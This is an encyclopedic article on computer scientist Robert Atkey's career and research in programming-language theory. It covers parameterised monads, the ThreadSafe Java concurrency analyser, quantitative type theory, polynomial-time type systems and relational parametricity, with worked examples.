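# Robert Atkey: career and research in programming languages

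## Atkey's career and the field he works in

Robert (Bob) Atkey is a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. He works on the theory of programming languages, which covers the rules that determine which programs a language accepts and the mathematics that explains what those programs mean. Many of his papers are about type systems, particularly ones that track how a program uses memory and other resources. Since 2020 he has also published on verifying neural networks.

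### From Edinburgh to Strathclyde

Atkey trained at the University of Edinburgh's Laboratory for Foundations of Computer Science. His early research there included work on LFPL, a small language by Martin Hofmann that limits how much memory a program can use. Atkey wrote the latest of the three prototype compilers listed on the university's project page, *Type Systems for Resource Bounded Programming and Compilation*. His 2006 doctoral thesis, *Substructural Simple Type Theories for Separation and In-place Update*, is about type systems that control how programs share and overwrite memory. In it, he thanks David Aspinall as his supervisor and Ian Stark as his second supervisor, and credits a larger project, Mobile Resource Guarantees, with the original motivation.

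He was still at Edinburgh in 2009, when his papers gave the laboratory's address and a research council grant named ReQueST paid for at least one of them. The University of Edinburgh's *Publications* lists his papers of 2009 and 2010 under RESA, a project to build a demonstration tool for finding Java programs that misuse resources. By August 2011 he had moved to Glasgow. The MSP group's *Older news* includes a job advertisement from that month, and two more from 2012, that list him among the current staff of Strathclyde's Mathematically Structured Programming group. None of these records gives his job title between 2006 and 2013 or the date of the move, but the grants and addresses suggest that he held a series of research posts.

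From 2013 to 2014 he developed software at Contemplate Ltd, an Edinburgh company. His University of Strathclyde staff page, *Dr Robert Atkey*, lists him as Senior Lecturer but does not date the promotion. The personal statement on the page describes him as Chancellor's Fellow and Lecturer, but it probably dates from 2016, since it mentions a 2017 conference as upcoming.

### Types, dependent types and semantics

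A type system is a set of rules that assigns each part of a program a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names". Programs that break the rules are rejected before they run. A program that passes is guaranteed to respect its types in every run on every input, whereas testing checks only the inputs tried. But the guarantee covers only what the types describe. Stark (2006), in *Resource Guarantees and PCC*, illustrated this limit with a mock syllogism: well-typed programs don't go wrong, all Java programs are typed, so no Java program will go wrong. In practice, Java programs often go wrong. For instance, the type "list of names" doesn't stop a program from trying to read the first name in an empty list.

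A dependent type can rule that out, because it mentions a value. Write `Vec A n` for the type of lists that hold exactly `n` elements of type `A`. Two common operations then have these types:

```
head   : Vec A (n + 1) → A
append : Vec A m → Vec A n → Vec A (m + n)
```

The operation `head` returns the first element of a list. It accepts only lists of length `n + 1`, which is never zero, so the type checker rejects any attempt to apply it to an empty list. The operation `append` joins two lists, and the checker has to confirm that the length of the result is the sum of their lengths. If the first list is empty, the result is the second list, whose length `n` equals `0 + n`. Otherwise, the first list is one element followed by a shorter list of length `k`. The program joins that shorter list to the second one, which gives length `k + n`, and then puts the element back on the front, which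 gives `(k + n) + 1`. This equals `(k + 1) + n`, as the type requires. A programmer who drops an element by mistake gets an error message instead of a wrong answer, but the checker doesn't catch elements in the wrong order, because the type specifies only the length.

The drawback is that the checker now has to handle arithmetic and cannot verify every equation without help. If a program has a list of length m + n and needs one of length n + m, the programmer usually has to supply a proof that the two numbers are equal. In a dependently typed language, that proof is itself a program, because a type can express a proposition and any program of that type proves it. Interactive theorem provers such as Agda and Rocq (formerly Coq), in which a person writes a proof and the machine checks it, are based on this idea.

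A mathematical semantics, which assigns a mathematical object to every type and every program, can be used to check that the rules guarantee what they are meant to. In the simplest kind, a type is a set and a program is a function. `Vec A n` becomes the set of n-tuples of elements of A, and `append` becomes a function that takes an m-tuple and an n-tuple to an (m + n)-tuple. One can then prove that every program the rules accept corresponds to a function of the right kind. A semantics also defines when two programs mean the same thing, so that a compiler can safely replace one with the other. It can also expose bad rules. In his thesis, Atkey found that one calculus for overwriting memory broke the basic law that one may substitute an expression for a variable of the same type. His search for a mathematical model that would explain the failure led him to the idea many Haskell programmers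 know him for.

### Parameterised monads

Plain functions are a poor model of programs that read files or change memory, because such programs do more than turn an input into an output. Around 1990 Eugenio Moggi proposed modelling them by adding, for each type A, a type TA of computations that yield an A when they run. T is a *monad* if it comes with two well-behaved operations. One turns a value into a computation that only returns that value. The other turns a computation that yields a second computation into a single computation that runs both in order. For a program with a memory of type S, TA is the set of functions from S to S × A, which take the old memory and return the new memory and a result.

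The weakness is that S stays the same from start to finish, so the types cannot distinguish a moment when a file is open from a moment when it is closed. Atkey (2009), in *Parameterised notions of computation*, replaced TA with T(S₁, S₂, A), the type of computations that start in a state S₁, end in a state S₂ and yield an A. The two operations become:

```
return   : A → T(S, S, A)
sequence : T(S₁, S₂, T(S₂, S₃, A)) → T(S₁, S₃, A)
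```

A computation that does nothing leaves the state unchanged. Two computations can run one after the other only if the second begins in the state where the first ends.

Take a file with two states, closed and open, and write 1 for the type of operations that return nothing of interest:

```
open  : T(closed, open, 1)
read  : T(open, open, Text)
close : T(open, closed, 1)
```

Opening and then reading works because `open` ends in the state where `read` begins, and the pair has type T(closed, open, Text). Adding `close` at the end and keeping the text as the result gives T(closed, closed, Text). A program that reads first has no type, because the file starts out closed and `read` has to start from open, so the checker rejects it. It also rejects a program that reads after `close`. If the language requires every complete program to have a type of the form T(closed, closed, A), programs that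 leave the file open are rejected too. The scheme fixes the end state in advance, so an `open` that may fail because the file is missing needs a richer type.

Atkey's own example is similar. It describes a device that is inactive, initialising or active and accepts different commands in each state. Another of his examples is more like the lists above. Its states are numbers that give the depth of a stack of values in a simple machine. Pushing a value changes the depth from n to n + 1. Addition changes it from n + 2 to n + 1, because it removes two numbers and puts back their sum. A program built from these operations can never try to take a value from an empty stack.

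With two files, every operation on one has to specify the state of the other, even though it never touches it. To avoid this, Atkey introduced combined states, written S ⊗ S′, and an operation that lifts a computation on one part of the state to the whole, leaving the rest unchanged. He did not have a satisfactory treatment of functions that keep a piece of the state for later use, and listed this as an unresolved problem.

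Philip Wadler came close to the same definition in 1994, as Atkey acknowledges, and pointed out that his own structure was not a monad. Atkey supplied the general definition, a range of examples, and a small language whose rules match the mathematics exactly. A companion paper, *Algebras for Parameterised Monads* (Atkey, 2009), describes such computations by the equations they obey. For example, reading the memory twice in a row is the same as reading it once, and reading without using the result is the same as not reading. Equations like these allow a compiler to delete the redundant step.

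Atkey describes parameterised monads as a popular way to track effects in his statement on the University of Strathclyde page. He is not a neutral judge, but programmers did adopt them. The Haskell module *Control.Effect.Parameterised*, available on Hackage, implements them and credits him.

### ThreadSafe

At Contemplate, Atkey worked with a very different sort of program, large bodies of existing Java code that often had no written account of what they should do. The company's product, ThreadSafe, checked for concurrency mistakes. Threads are parts of a program that run at the same time and share memory. When two threads use the same data without coordination, the result can depend on which gets there first, a defect called a race. Programmers usually prevent races with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. But locks can cause deadlock, in which two threads each wait forever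 for a lock that the other holds. Such bugs may appear once in a million runs, so testing is a poor way to find them.

ThreadSafe is a static analysis tool, which examines a program without running it. Contemplate released the first public version in August 2013, according to InfoQ's *ThreadSafe Concurrency Static Analysis Tool Announces First Public Release* (2013). *THREADSAFE* (2015), by Atkey and Donald Sannella of Edinburgh, gives the fullest description of the tool and lists both Strathclyde and Contemplate addresses for Atkey. The tool analyses compiled Java one class at a time. It starts from each method that outside code can call, follows calls into the class's own private and protected methods, and estimates at each instruction which objects the program touches and which locks it holds. More than a dozen checkers then search the results for suspicious patterns. One gathers every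 access to a given piece of data and warns if the accesses are all locked but have no lock in common, or if most hold a lock and a few do not.

The analysis is deliberately unsound, meaning it can miss real bugs, so it offers much weaker assurance than a type system's guarantee. For example, it assumes that a field that held a lock at one moment still holds the same lock a few lines later. This trade-off lets it analyze programs of more than a million lines without help from the programmer.

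Atkey and Sannella's lessons from industry were mostly about people. They wrote that the hard part of building the tool was deciding what it should report. Two accesses with different locks might be a genuine race, a race too rare for anyone ever to see, or safe for reasons the tool cannot detect. Some developers treated false alarms as noise, while others rewrote correct code to make a warning go away. Most leaned towards leaving working code alone unless the bug was obvious and serious. Atkey and Sannella thought this was often sensible, since a quick fix to code that nobody fully understands can make it less reliable. They concluded that a long list of false alarms does more damage to a commercial tool than a moderate number of missed bugs.

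ThreadSafe had no formal specification either, despite its makers' background. The team relied on more than 500 small tests, each marked with whether the tool should report a problem, and compared the tool's output on a collection of real programs before and after every change. Classifying all the findings on those programs proved too much work for a small company.

They tested ThreadSafe and FindBugs on an IBM benchmark with 37 concurrency bugs. FindBugs was free and, at the time, the most widely used tool of its kind for Java.

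| Tool and setting | Bugs found | False alarms | False alarms as share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreadSafe, default | 14 (38%) | 11 | 44% |
| ThreadSafe, sensitive | 19 (51%) | 16 | 46% |
| FindBugs, default | 7 (19%) | 5 | 42% |
| FindBugs, sensitive | 9 (24%) | 11 | 55% |

ThreadSafe found about twice as many bugs, but even at its most sensitive setting it missed nearly half. The comparison is limited because the tool's own developers ran it and judged by hand which findings were real, and because most of the programs are small student coursework. The developers could not publish a comparison with commercial rivals because the rivals' licences forbid it.

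The product appears to be inactive. Its entry on Eclipse Marketplace (2013), a catalogue of add-ons for programmers, last changed in March 2015 and recorded no installs from September to November 2026. Research on the problem has continued, and some of it starts from the theory. *Scalable Thread-Safety Analysis of Java Classes with CodeQL* (2025) defines thread safety, proves that certain properties of a class ensure it, and then automates the check. An evaluation on 1,000 leading repositories from the code-sharing site GitHub included 1,992 classes that their programmers had labelled thread-safe, and found thousands of errors. The labels matter because they record what the programmers intended, which Atkey and Sannella had to work without.

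### The Strathclyde group and his collaborators

The Mathematically Structured Programming group dates from July 2008, and Neil Ghani was one of its founders. It draws on type theory, logic and category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together, and its stated aim is to turn a mathematical understanding of computation into better programming languages. In 2011 it had five named staff and six doctoral students. The MSP group's *People*, which reflects the position at about the end of 2025, lists eight academic staff and sixteen students, and gives Atkey's current interests as the mixing of linear and dependent types and the development of safe and verified AI. (Linear types restrict how often a program may use a value.)

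Atkey did much of his work on types with other members of the group. In 2013, the year he joined Contemplate, he published a paper with Conor McBride, who specialises in dependently typed programming, on guarded recursion, a discipline for programs that produce endless streams of data. He also worked with Ghani and Patricia Johann on parametricity, the principle that a program which works for every type must treat all types alike, and the three extended it to dependent types in 2014. Johann had left the group in 2013 for a chair at Appalachian State University, and Ghani is now a former member too.

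Atkey works on neural networks with a mostly different group of people. His first paper on the subject listed in dblp's *Robert Atkey* appeared in 2020. Written with Wen Kokke, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Daniel Kienitz and his former supervisor Aspinall, it is about using types to check properties of networks. Atkey went on to develop Vehicle, a language for specifying what a neural network should do, with Komendantskaya and Kokke, who was also his colleague at Strathclyde for a time. Matthew Daggitt joined them and is the first author of the Vehicle papers, which began to appear in 2022. Kokke and Atkey also share an interest in pure logic, and in 2024 they published a new proof of a classic kind of result about when detours can be removed from formal proofs.

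## Types that track how programs use resources

An ordinary type system lets a program use a variable several times, ignore it, or reorder its variables. Logicians call these permissions contraction, weakening and exchange. A substructural type system removes at least one of them. The idea comes from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard published in 1987. In linear logic, an assumption is a resource that a proof must use exactly once, unless it carries a special mark.

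### Separation and overwriting in the thesis

In his thesis, Atkey mainly restricted contraction, the permission to use a variable twice. This restriction can mean that different variables refer to parts of memory that do not overlap (the separation reading), or that a variable is a permission that the program uses up (the number-of-uses reading). The two readings can give different results for the same program. Peter O'Hearn gives the example of a function that takes a value x, then a function f, and returns f x x. A system that counts uses rejects it because it uses x twice, but a system that tracks separation accepts it because x only has to share no memory with the data already held by the outer function, which holds none.

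In O'Hearn and David Pym's αλ-calculus, a small formal language, the list of variables shows which ones may share memory. Groups separated by a comma must not share memory, while groups separated by a semicolon may. In `(a; b), (c; d)`, for example, a and b must not share memory with c or d, but a may share with b, and c may share with d.

This notation cannot express every pattern of separation. Suppose w must be apart from x, x from y, and y from z, while every other pair may share. Any αλ list of these four variables divides into two groups at its outermost comma or semicolon. A comma there separates every variable in one group from every variable in the other, which forbids some permitted sharing however the four are divided. A semicolon lets the two groups share, which always loses a required separation. Atkey's first calculus, λsep, replaces the punctuation with an explicit list of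 the pairs that must be apart, here `[w#x, x#y, y#z]`. Function types have such lists too, so a function can require its first two arguments to be separate but let either share with the third.

His second calculus, λinplc, is about in-place update, in which a program saves memory by overwriting old data. It draws on a linear type system by Wadler and on Hofmann's LFPL, the language for which Atkey had written a compiler. Write ♦ for the type of a free memory cell and [A] for the type of a cell that contains a value of type A. The operation `store` puts a value into a free cell, and `retrieve` returns a cell together with its contents. Without restrictions, a programmer with one free cell d could write:

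```
let x = store(d, 2) in
let y = store(d, true) in
let (d′, i) = retrieve(x) in
i + 4
```

The first line puts the number 2 into the cell and names the result x, of type [Int]. The second line overwrites the number with `true`. The third line reads through x, which should give a number but gives a boolean, so the program fails there or at the addition. Overwriting the cell would have been safe if nothing else referred to it, but x still did, and with the old type. λinplc rejects the program because d appears twice.

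λinplc lets programs copy and discard values such as numbers and booleans, because they occupy no updatable memory and copying them does no harm. This exemption broke the law of substitution. If x is a number, the pair (x, x) is acceptable, but replacing x with `location(d)`, the numerical address of a cell d, gives `(location(d), location(d))`, which uses the cell twice and has no type. The remedy is to compute the address first and copy only the resulting number.

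### Quantitative type theory

The thesis covers only simple types, which do not mention values. Dependent types are harder to combine with linear logic. Take a program that receives a number n and a number x smaller than n, and returns x. With `Fin(n)` for the type of whole numbers below n, one writes:

```
n : Nat, x : Fin(n) ⊢ x : Fin(n)
```

The context, to the left of the ⊢, lists the available variables. The program and its type are to the right. The program never uses n when it runs, but n occurs twice in the types. In linear logic, a variable's presence in the context means that the program uses it exactly once, so n must be left out. But the type `Fin(n)` has no meaning without n.

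Atkey (2018) pointed out in *Syntax and Semantics of Quantitative Type Theory* that confusing the two kinds of use also wastes memory. The operation that adds an element to a list of length n takes n as an argument, so a naive compiler stores a length beside every element. If it represents each length n by n marks, a list of 1,000 elements contains about 500,000 marks, and the memory needed grows with the square of the list's length.

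Earlier designers split the context into unrestricted variables and linear ones, and let types mention only the unrestricted ones. A type then cannot state anything about a linear value, not even that a program returns it unchanged. In 2016 Conor McBride proposed giving every variable a usage and counting an occurrence in a type as zero uses. A variable with usage 0 stays in the context, where types can mention it, but the compiler erases it before the program runs.

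Usages come from a semiring, a set with an addition and a multiplication that obey the usual laws but no subtraction. Addition combines the uses in two parts of a program. Multiplication handles a use inside something that the program itself uses several times. A common choice is {0, 1, ω}, where ω stands for many: 1 + 1 = ω, ω plus anything is ω, and ω · ω = ω. The whole numbers also form a semiring and give exact counts. Zero has the properties that types need. Since 0 + ρ = ρ, a mention in a type adds nothing to the count, and since 0 · ρ = 0, even a computation inside a type is free. (Atkey's later quantitative linear logic shares the word "quantitative", but its numbers measure truth and not use.)

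Quantitative type theory (QTT) is Atkey's corrected and extended version of McBride's system. Its statements have this form, with each usage written in front of its variable:

```
ρ₁ x₁ : S₁, …, ρₙ xₙ : Sₙ  ⊢  σ M : T
```

The program M has type T and uses the variable x₁ ρ₁ times, x₂ ρ₂ times, and so on. The usage σ of the result is 1 if M is meant to be run and 0 if M is only mentioned in types. When σ is 0, all the usages in the context are also 0, and the ordinary rules of dependent type theory apply without restriction. Every program with σ = 1 also has a copy with σ = 0, so a programmer can prove things about a resource-limited program without using up its resources.

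A function type `(π x : S) → T` records that the function uses its argument π times. The rule for applying a function M to an argument N is:

```
Γ₁ ⊢ σ M : (π x : S) → T        Γ₂ ⊢ σ′ N : S
-----------------------------------------------
         Γ₁ + πΓ₂  ⊢  σ M N : T[N/x]
```

Γ₁ and Γ₂ list the same variables with possibly different usages, and T[N/x] is T with N in place of x. The usage σ′ is 0 if π or σ is 0, and 1 otherwise. For each variable, the application's usage is the function's usage plus π times the argument's usage.

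For instance, if uses are counted in whole numbers, the function `double x = x + x` has π = 2 because it uses its argument twice. The argument `y + y + y` uses `y` three times and `double` itself does not use `y`, so `double (y + y + y)` uses `y` 0 + 2 × 3 = 6 times, matching the six occurrences in the expanded sum. If the function expression also used `y` once, the total would be 7. In {0, 1, ω}, both 2 and 3 become ω, and the type records only that `y` has many uses. If a function uses its argument only in types, π is 0 and the argument adds nothing to the count, however often it mentions `y`.

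McBride had allowed any usage on a result, and Atkey found that this made substitution fail. His counterexample wraps a function f, which uses its argument once, as `λx. f x` and gives the wrapper a type that declares ω uses. At result usage 1, the wrapper is invalid because its body uses x only once. At result usage ω, both counts are multiplied by ω, which gives ω each time, so the wrapper is valid. The program g (g y), in which g has usage ω, is also valid. Replacing g with the wrapper puts the outer copy at usage 1 and the inner copy at usage ω. The wrapper has no type at usage 1, so substitution has turned a valid program into an invalid one.

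Atkey fixed this by allowing only 0 and 1 on results. Multiplying by ω can then no longer hide a mismatch, so substitution holds. The resulting system is rather rigid, because a function whose type declares ω uses cannot use its argument just once. He mentioned the alternative of letting programs use a variable less often than its annotation allows, but left it for later work.

To show that the counts describe what happens when a program runs, Atkey built a realisability model, which relates each mathematical value to the code that implements it. The code belongs to an algebra that allows copying and discarding only for data supplied in the right quantity. A program with σ = 1 corresponds to a function that a single piece of code computes, given each input in the quantity specified by its usage. A program with σ = 0 corresponds to a function that needs no code. All erased inputs have the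 same dummy representation, so the code cannot depend on them. The construction also gives a way to extract efficient code from a typed program. It originally required every value in a context to have an implementation, though values that appear only in types may have none. Atkey (2023) corrected this mistake in *Polynomial Time and Dependent Types*.

Abel (2018), in *Resourceful Dependent Types*, presents a theorem of Atkey's about linear programs that turn one list of keys into another and can do nothing with a key except compare it with others. The comparison returns both keys, since it would otherwise use them up. The output of such a program is always a rearrangement of its input, because the program cannot invent, copy or drop a key. Anyone who writes a sorting program this way only has to prove that the result is in order. Atkey checked the theorem in Agda.

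### Idris 2 and a general framework

*Idris 2* (Brady, 2021), by Edwin Brady of the University of St Andrews, describes the first full programming language with QTT at its core. The language uses {0, 1, ω} but treats ω as no restriction, which avoids the rigidity of the 2018 rules. Brady wrote Idris 2 in itself, and it could rebuild itself on a laptop in about 90 seconds.

Brady found usage 0 the most valuable for everyday programming. Designers of dependently typed languages had struggled for decades to determine which values a compiler can erase, and in Idris 2 the type specifies this. One of his examples is run-length encoding, which compresses a list by storing each run of equal elements as one element and a count. The type of the compressed list refers to the original list, so the checker can confirm that decompression restores it. Idris 2 rejects a decompression function that just returns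 the original list from the type, because that list has usage 0 and does not exist at run time.

Usage 1 suits resources such as file handles, which a program cannot discard without first closing the file, as *Builtin Types viewed as Inductive Families* (2023) notes. Brady's example is a cash machine with three states: ready, card inserted, and PIN verified. Most operations require the machine to be in a suitable state and return it in the same state or a new one, much as in Atkey's parameterised monads. Brady's approach avoids two weaknesses of those monads. First, every resource is a separate linear argument, so an operation on one need not mention the others. Second, the operation that checks the PIN returns a machine whose state depends on the outcome, so a program has to inspect the outcome before it can dispense cash.

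Brady still called usage 1 experimental, and Idris 2 programmers can generally do without it. Usage 1 also guarantees less than the thesis needed for overwriting memory. A function with a linear argument will not share that argument from then on, but other code may have shared it already. Brady solves this for arrays by offering only one way to create them, which passes each new array directly to code that must use it linearly. QTT also has no way to write a function that is generic in a usage, so Brady had to supply separate versions of one basic operation for 0, 1 and ω. He listed this as the most important limitation to address.

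Substitution had failed in both λinplc and McBride's system, and Atkey's doctoral student James Wood looked for a way to prove it once for many systems. Wood's *A Framework for Semiring-Annotated Type Systems* (2024) provides an Agda framework for describing languages with restricted variables. Every language described in it comes with renaming and substitution operations. Examples include linear logic and a modal logic in which some variables are unavailable inside a box. The framework extends earlier work on simply typed languages, so it does not replace the substitution proof for QTT.

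### Types that guarantee polynomial time

In *Polynomial Time and Dependent Types*, a conference paper from January 2024, Atkey used QTT to limit how long programs run. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some polynomial in the size of its input, such as n² or 5n³. Theorists commonly treat such programs as feasible to run. A program can exceed every polynomial bound if it loops over numbers it has computed itself, because repeated addition gives multiplication and repeated multiplication gives exponentials.

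Atkey offered two ways to prevent this. In the cons-free system, a program may copy the numbers in its input and loop over them, but may not build new ones. Copying allows nested loops, which let a program take n² or n³ steps. The program may not copy functions, because it could then use them to imitate new numbers.

The other system reuses LFPL's diamonds. Building a number takes one ♦ for zero and one for each step above it. A program cannot create diamonds, but a loop releases those stored in the number it consumes. Programs also cannot copy numbers, so in a nested loop, the outer loop rebuilds its number as it goes and the inner loop runs over the part rebuilt so far. For n = 10, the inner loop takes 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 steps, 45 in total. With k levels of nesting, the total is the binomial coefficient "n choose k", and combinations of these can produce every polynomial.

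The restrictions apply only to code that runs. Numbers and diamonds are unrestricted in types, where usage is 0, so a programmer can write insertion sort under the restrictions and then use ordinary dependent type theory to prove that it sorts.

The main theorem for the diamond system applies to any program M that takes a number n, uses it once and returns a result of type T(n). For each such M, there is a piece of untyped code and a polynomial p such that, for every n, the code stops within p(n + 1) steps and returns a correct implementation of M's result. A similar theorem holds for the cons-free system. Conversely, both systems can express every polynomial-time computation.

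The proof, which adapts a method by Ugo Dal Lago and Hofmann, gives each value a potential (m, p). The number m measures how much data there is to loop over, and the polynomial p measures how many steps the code takes. Together they allow p(m) steps of computation. Putting code that takes p(x) steps inside a loop raises the number of steps to x · p(x), which is one degree higher but still a polynomial.

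The two systems differ in how they combine sizes. A number n has size n + 1. The cons-free system takes the maximum of two sizes, so copying a number requires no extra size. But the successor of n needs size n + 2, which is larger than the maximum of 1 and n + 1. The diamond system adds sizes, so a diamond of size 1 and a number of size n + 1 give the required n + 2, while two copies of n would need 2n + 2. Atkey checked the key soundness results in Agda, but not the construction of the full model of QTT.

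He also defined well-known classes of problems inside the theory. A problem is in P if a typed program decides it. It is in NP if a typed program that may guess has some sequence of guesses leading to "yes" exactly when the right answer is yes. His definition of BPP, the class for randomised programs with a bounded chance of error, needs another condition. The definition requires only that the program say yes with probability at least 2/3 exactly when the right answer is yes, so the probability of a wrong yes can be just under 2/3. The standard definition caps that probability at 1/3.

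A larger gap is the Cook–Levin theorem, which states that every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, a problem about satisfying logical formulas. Its proof encodes a program's source code as a formula, but a proof inside Atkey's theory can't access source code. He suggested adding an axiom that supplies the code, hoping for a complexity theory that doesn't need to mention machines.

### Rival systems

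Several researchers disagree with McBride's decision to count uses in types as zero. Abel proposed a variant in which a function type has two quantities, one for use in the program and one for use in the type of the result. His quantities are sets of possible counts. The program "if b then x else e" uses x once or not at all, which he records as {0, 1}. The 2018 rules for QTT reject this program under the usages 0, 1 and ω, because both branches must use x equally often. Atkey relaxed the rules for his polynomial-time systems so that a program may use a variable less often than its annotation allows.

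Later systems by Moon and colleagues (2021), Choudhury and colleagues (2021) and Abel and colleagues (2023) also track usage in types. Atkey objected that they contain no complete copy of unrestricted type theory, so it is unclear how to reason freely about programs in them. A system by Fu and colleagues (2022) is closer to QTT but lacks a type whose elements are themselves types, which Atkey needed to define P and NP. Atkey is a rival designer, and his comparisons favour features that his own applications need. The other systems give a programmer more information about how a type itself depends on a variable.

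By 2024 Wood counted Idris among the four widely used proof assistants based on dependent types, so QTT had a real user base. The polynomial-time version had no implementation when Atkey published it. Idris 2 cannot serve as one, because it does not distinguish data that a program may loop over from data that it may only inspect. Atkey also left open whether the type checker could run in polynomial time.

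## Parametricity and guarded recursion

Between 2012 and 2014, Atkey published five papers on what one can deduce about a program from its type alone. Four concern parametricity, which requires generic programs to treat all types alike. The fifth, with McBride, uses types to guarantee that a program with endless output never gets stuck.

### Theorems from types

In *Abstraction and Invariance for Algebraically Indexed Types*, Atkey, Johann and Kennedy (2013) retell a fable that John Reynolds used in 1983 to explain parametricity. Two professors teach complex numbers. One writes a number as two coordinates, and the other as a distance and an angle. Once the students know the basic operations, the two classes can mix, because the rest of the theory is the same in either representation.

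Reynolds made this precise with relations. A relation between two types is a set of pairs, with one value from each type. In the fable, the relation pairs the two representations of each number. His principle is that, for any relation, a generic program takes related inputs to related outputs.

Take a program r that turns a list of any element type into a list of the same type:

```
r : ∀α. List α → List α
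```

The ∀α means that r works for every type α. Pick two types A and B and a function g from A to B, and relate a to b whenever g(a) = b. Relate two lists if they have the same length and related elements in every position. A list l then has exactly one partner, `map g l`, which is the result of applying g to every element. Since r takes related inputs to related outputs, `r (map g l)` must be the partner of `r l`. But the only partner of `r l` is `map g (r l)`, so:

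```
r (map g l) = map g (r l)
```

In *Theorems for Free!*, Wadler (1989) showed that every type yields a theorem of this kind. One of his examples is the function that drops the first element of a list. Applied to [1, 2, 3], it gives [3, 4] whether one adds 1 to each element before or after. The theorem does not cover a function that removes odd numbers, because that function works only on lists of integers and so lacks the generic type. It gives [2, 4] if the addition comes before and [3] if it comes after.

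The equation implies that r can only drop, repeat or rearrange elements, and that its choice can depend only on the length of the list. For a list l of length n, let g send each position to the element of l at that position. Then l is `map g [0, 1, …, n−1]`, so r's result on the list of positions determines its result on l. Types that also count how often each value is used can rule out dropping and repeating. The theorem assumes that programs cannot inspect types at run time. If r could test whether α was the type of integers, it could treat integers differently and the theorem would fail.

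### Type operators and dependent types

Reynolds worked with System F, a small language in which programs can be generic in a type. Its extension System Fω also lets them be generic in a type operator such as List, which turns one type into another. Type operators create a problem for parametricity proofs, which need identity extension, the property that if the relation for every type variable is equality, the relation for the whole type is equality too. Without it, a proof might show that two results are related but not that they are equal. For a type operator, it is not obvious what "equality" should mean, because the operator's relation has to turn relations into relations.

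In *Relational Parametricity for Higher Kinds*, Atkey (2012) constructed a relationally parametric model of System Fω. His later papers describe the model in terms of reflexive graphs. A reflexive graph consists of objects, relations between them, and a distinguished relation from each object to itself that serves as equality. For types, the objects are sets and the distinguished relation is ordinary equality. The same definition supplies the missing notion of equality for type operators.

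One benefit is that programmers can define data types without building them into the language. For example, a natural number n can be a generic program that applies a given step n times to a given starting value:

```
∀α. (α → α) → α → α
```

The numbers 0, 1 and 2 are easy to write in this form, and parametricity proves that the type contains only numbers. Atkey proved the corresponding result for indexed data types, such as a type of expressions in which each expression carries the type of its value. In *Parametricity for Primitive Nested Types and GADTs* (2021), Johann and Ghiorzi later studied nested types, a related family, but instead built them directly into the language and examined the free theorems that follow.

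With dependent types, a type's relation has to vary with the values the type mentions. In *A Relationally Parametric Model of Dependent Type Theory* (2014), Atkey, Ghani and Johann handled this by interpreting every type as a reflexive graph. They put two conditions on small types, the ones a program can be generic in. Within a small type, only equal elements may be related, and a relation between two small types may pair any two elements in at most one way.

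The familiar free theorems then still hold. For example, suppose M takes any small type X and an element of X, and returns an element of X. The model implies that `f (M x) = M (f x)` for every function f between small types. If the domain of f has a single element x, then M x must be x, so `f x = M (f x)`. Since f x can be any element of any small type, M always returns its input.

Encodings like the one for numbers also work for data types indexed by values, such as lists of length n, if a small type may quantify over all small types. This is a harder result. Others had already studied parametricity for dependent types, but Atkey, Ghani and Johann believed their model was the first to establish it.

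The restriction to small types matters because, as Nuyts, Vezzosi and Devriese showed in *Parametric Quantifiers for Dependent Type Theory* (2017), the theorems can fail in existing dependent type systems for programs that produce values of large types, such as the type of all small types. A program that returns a type can return the very type it was supposed to treat as a black box. The paper proposes extra quantifiers for variables that a program must treat parametrically.

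Atkey, Ghani and Johann also asked, but did not answer, whether Vladimir Voevodsky's univalence axiom has a version based on relations. The axiom makes two types equal if their elements correspond one to one. Parametricity often shows that no program can distinguish two types that are merely related, which is a weaker condition.

### Units, geometry and conservation laws

Reynolds's principle covers all relations between two types. In their 2013 paper, Atkey, Johann and Kennedy used only relations that come from an algebraic structure, such as changes of scale or movements of the plane. They gave a function that computes the area of a circle from its radius this type:

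```
area : ∀s. Real⟨s⟩ → Real⟨s · s⟩
```

Here s is any scale factor except 0, and Real⟨s⟩ relates each number x to s · x. Since related inputs give related outputs, area(s · r) = s² · area(r). Setting r = 1 gives area(s) = s² · area(1). Every program of this type therefore multiplies the square of its input by a constant, and the programmer only has to get the constant π right.

The method can also show that a program does not exist. A square root function would have type `∀s. Real⟨s · s⟩ → Real⟨s⟩`, which implies f(s² · x) = s · f(x). With s = −1, this becomes f(x) = −f(x), so f(x) is always 0. Therefore, no program built from ordinary arithmetic can compute square roots at this type. The paper uses different relations to show that cube roots remain impossible even if the language has a built-in square root.

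The type of a function that computes a triangle's area can express that the area stays the same when all three corners move by the same amount. A programmer may then take one corner as the origin, which mathematicians usually justify with "without loss of generality". If Real⟨ε⟩ instead relates numbers that differ by less than ε, the types limit how much small changes in the input can affect the output. If the indices are logical propositions that represent security levels, the types can stop secret data from influencing public results. Atkey, Johann and Kennedy checked the framework and most of their examples in Coq, but did not have a practical language or a type-checking algorithm.

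Physicists also draw conclusions from invariance. Emmy Noether proved that, for a certain kind of physical system, every continuous symmetry implies a conserved quantity. In *From Parametricity to Conservation Laws, via Noether's Theorem* (2014), Atkey derived the symmetry used in Noether's theorem from a type.

His first example is two particles of mass m on a line, joined by a spring of stiffness k. If their positions are x₁ and x₂ and their velocities v₁ and v₂, the system's Lagrangian, its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, is:

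```
L = ½m(v₁² + v₂²) − ½k(x₁ − x₂)²
```

Write R⟨y⟩ for numbers that increase by y when the whole system moves a distance y, and R⟨0⟩ for numbers that stay the same. In slightly simplified notation, L has this type, with inputs for time, the two positions and the two velocities:

```
L : ∀y. R⟨0⟩ × R⟨y⟩ × R⟨y⟩ × R⟨0⟩ × R⟨0⟩ → R⟨0⟩
```

The formula fits the type because subtracting one position from the other gives a number of type R⟨y − y⟩, which equals R⟨0⟩. Parametricity then gives a free theorem for every distance y:

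```
L(t, x₁ + y, x₂ + y, v₁, v₂) = L(t, x₁, x₂, v₁, v₂)
```

Atkey applies Noether's general theorem at this point, but for a translation the argument is short. Since changing y has no effect on L, differentiating with respect to y gives:

```
∂L/∂x₁ + ∂L/∂x₂ = 0
```

The Euler–Lagrange equations, which determine how the system moves, state that for each particle:

```
d/dt (∂L/∂vᵢ) = ∂L/∂xᵢ
```

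Adding the equations for the two particles gives zero on the right. On the left, ∂L/∂vᵢ is mvᵢ, so:

```
d/dt (mv₁ + mv₂) = 0
```

The total momentum is constant, and the proof never had to solve for the particles' paths.

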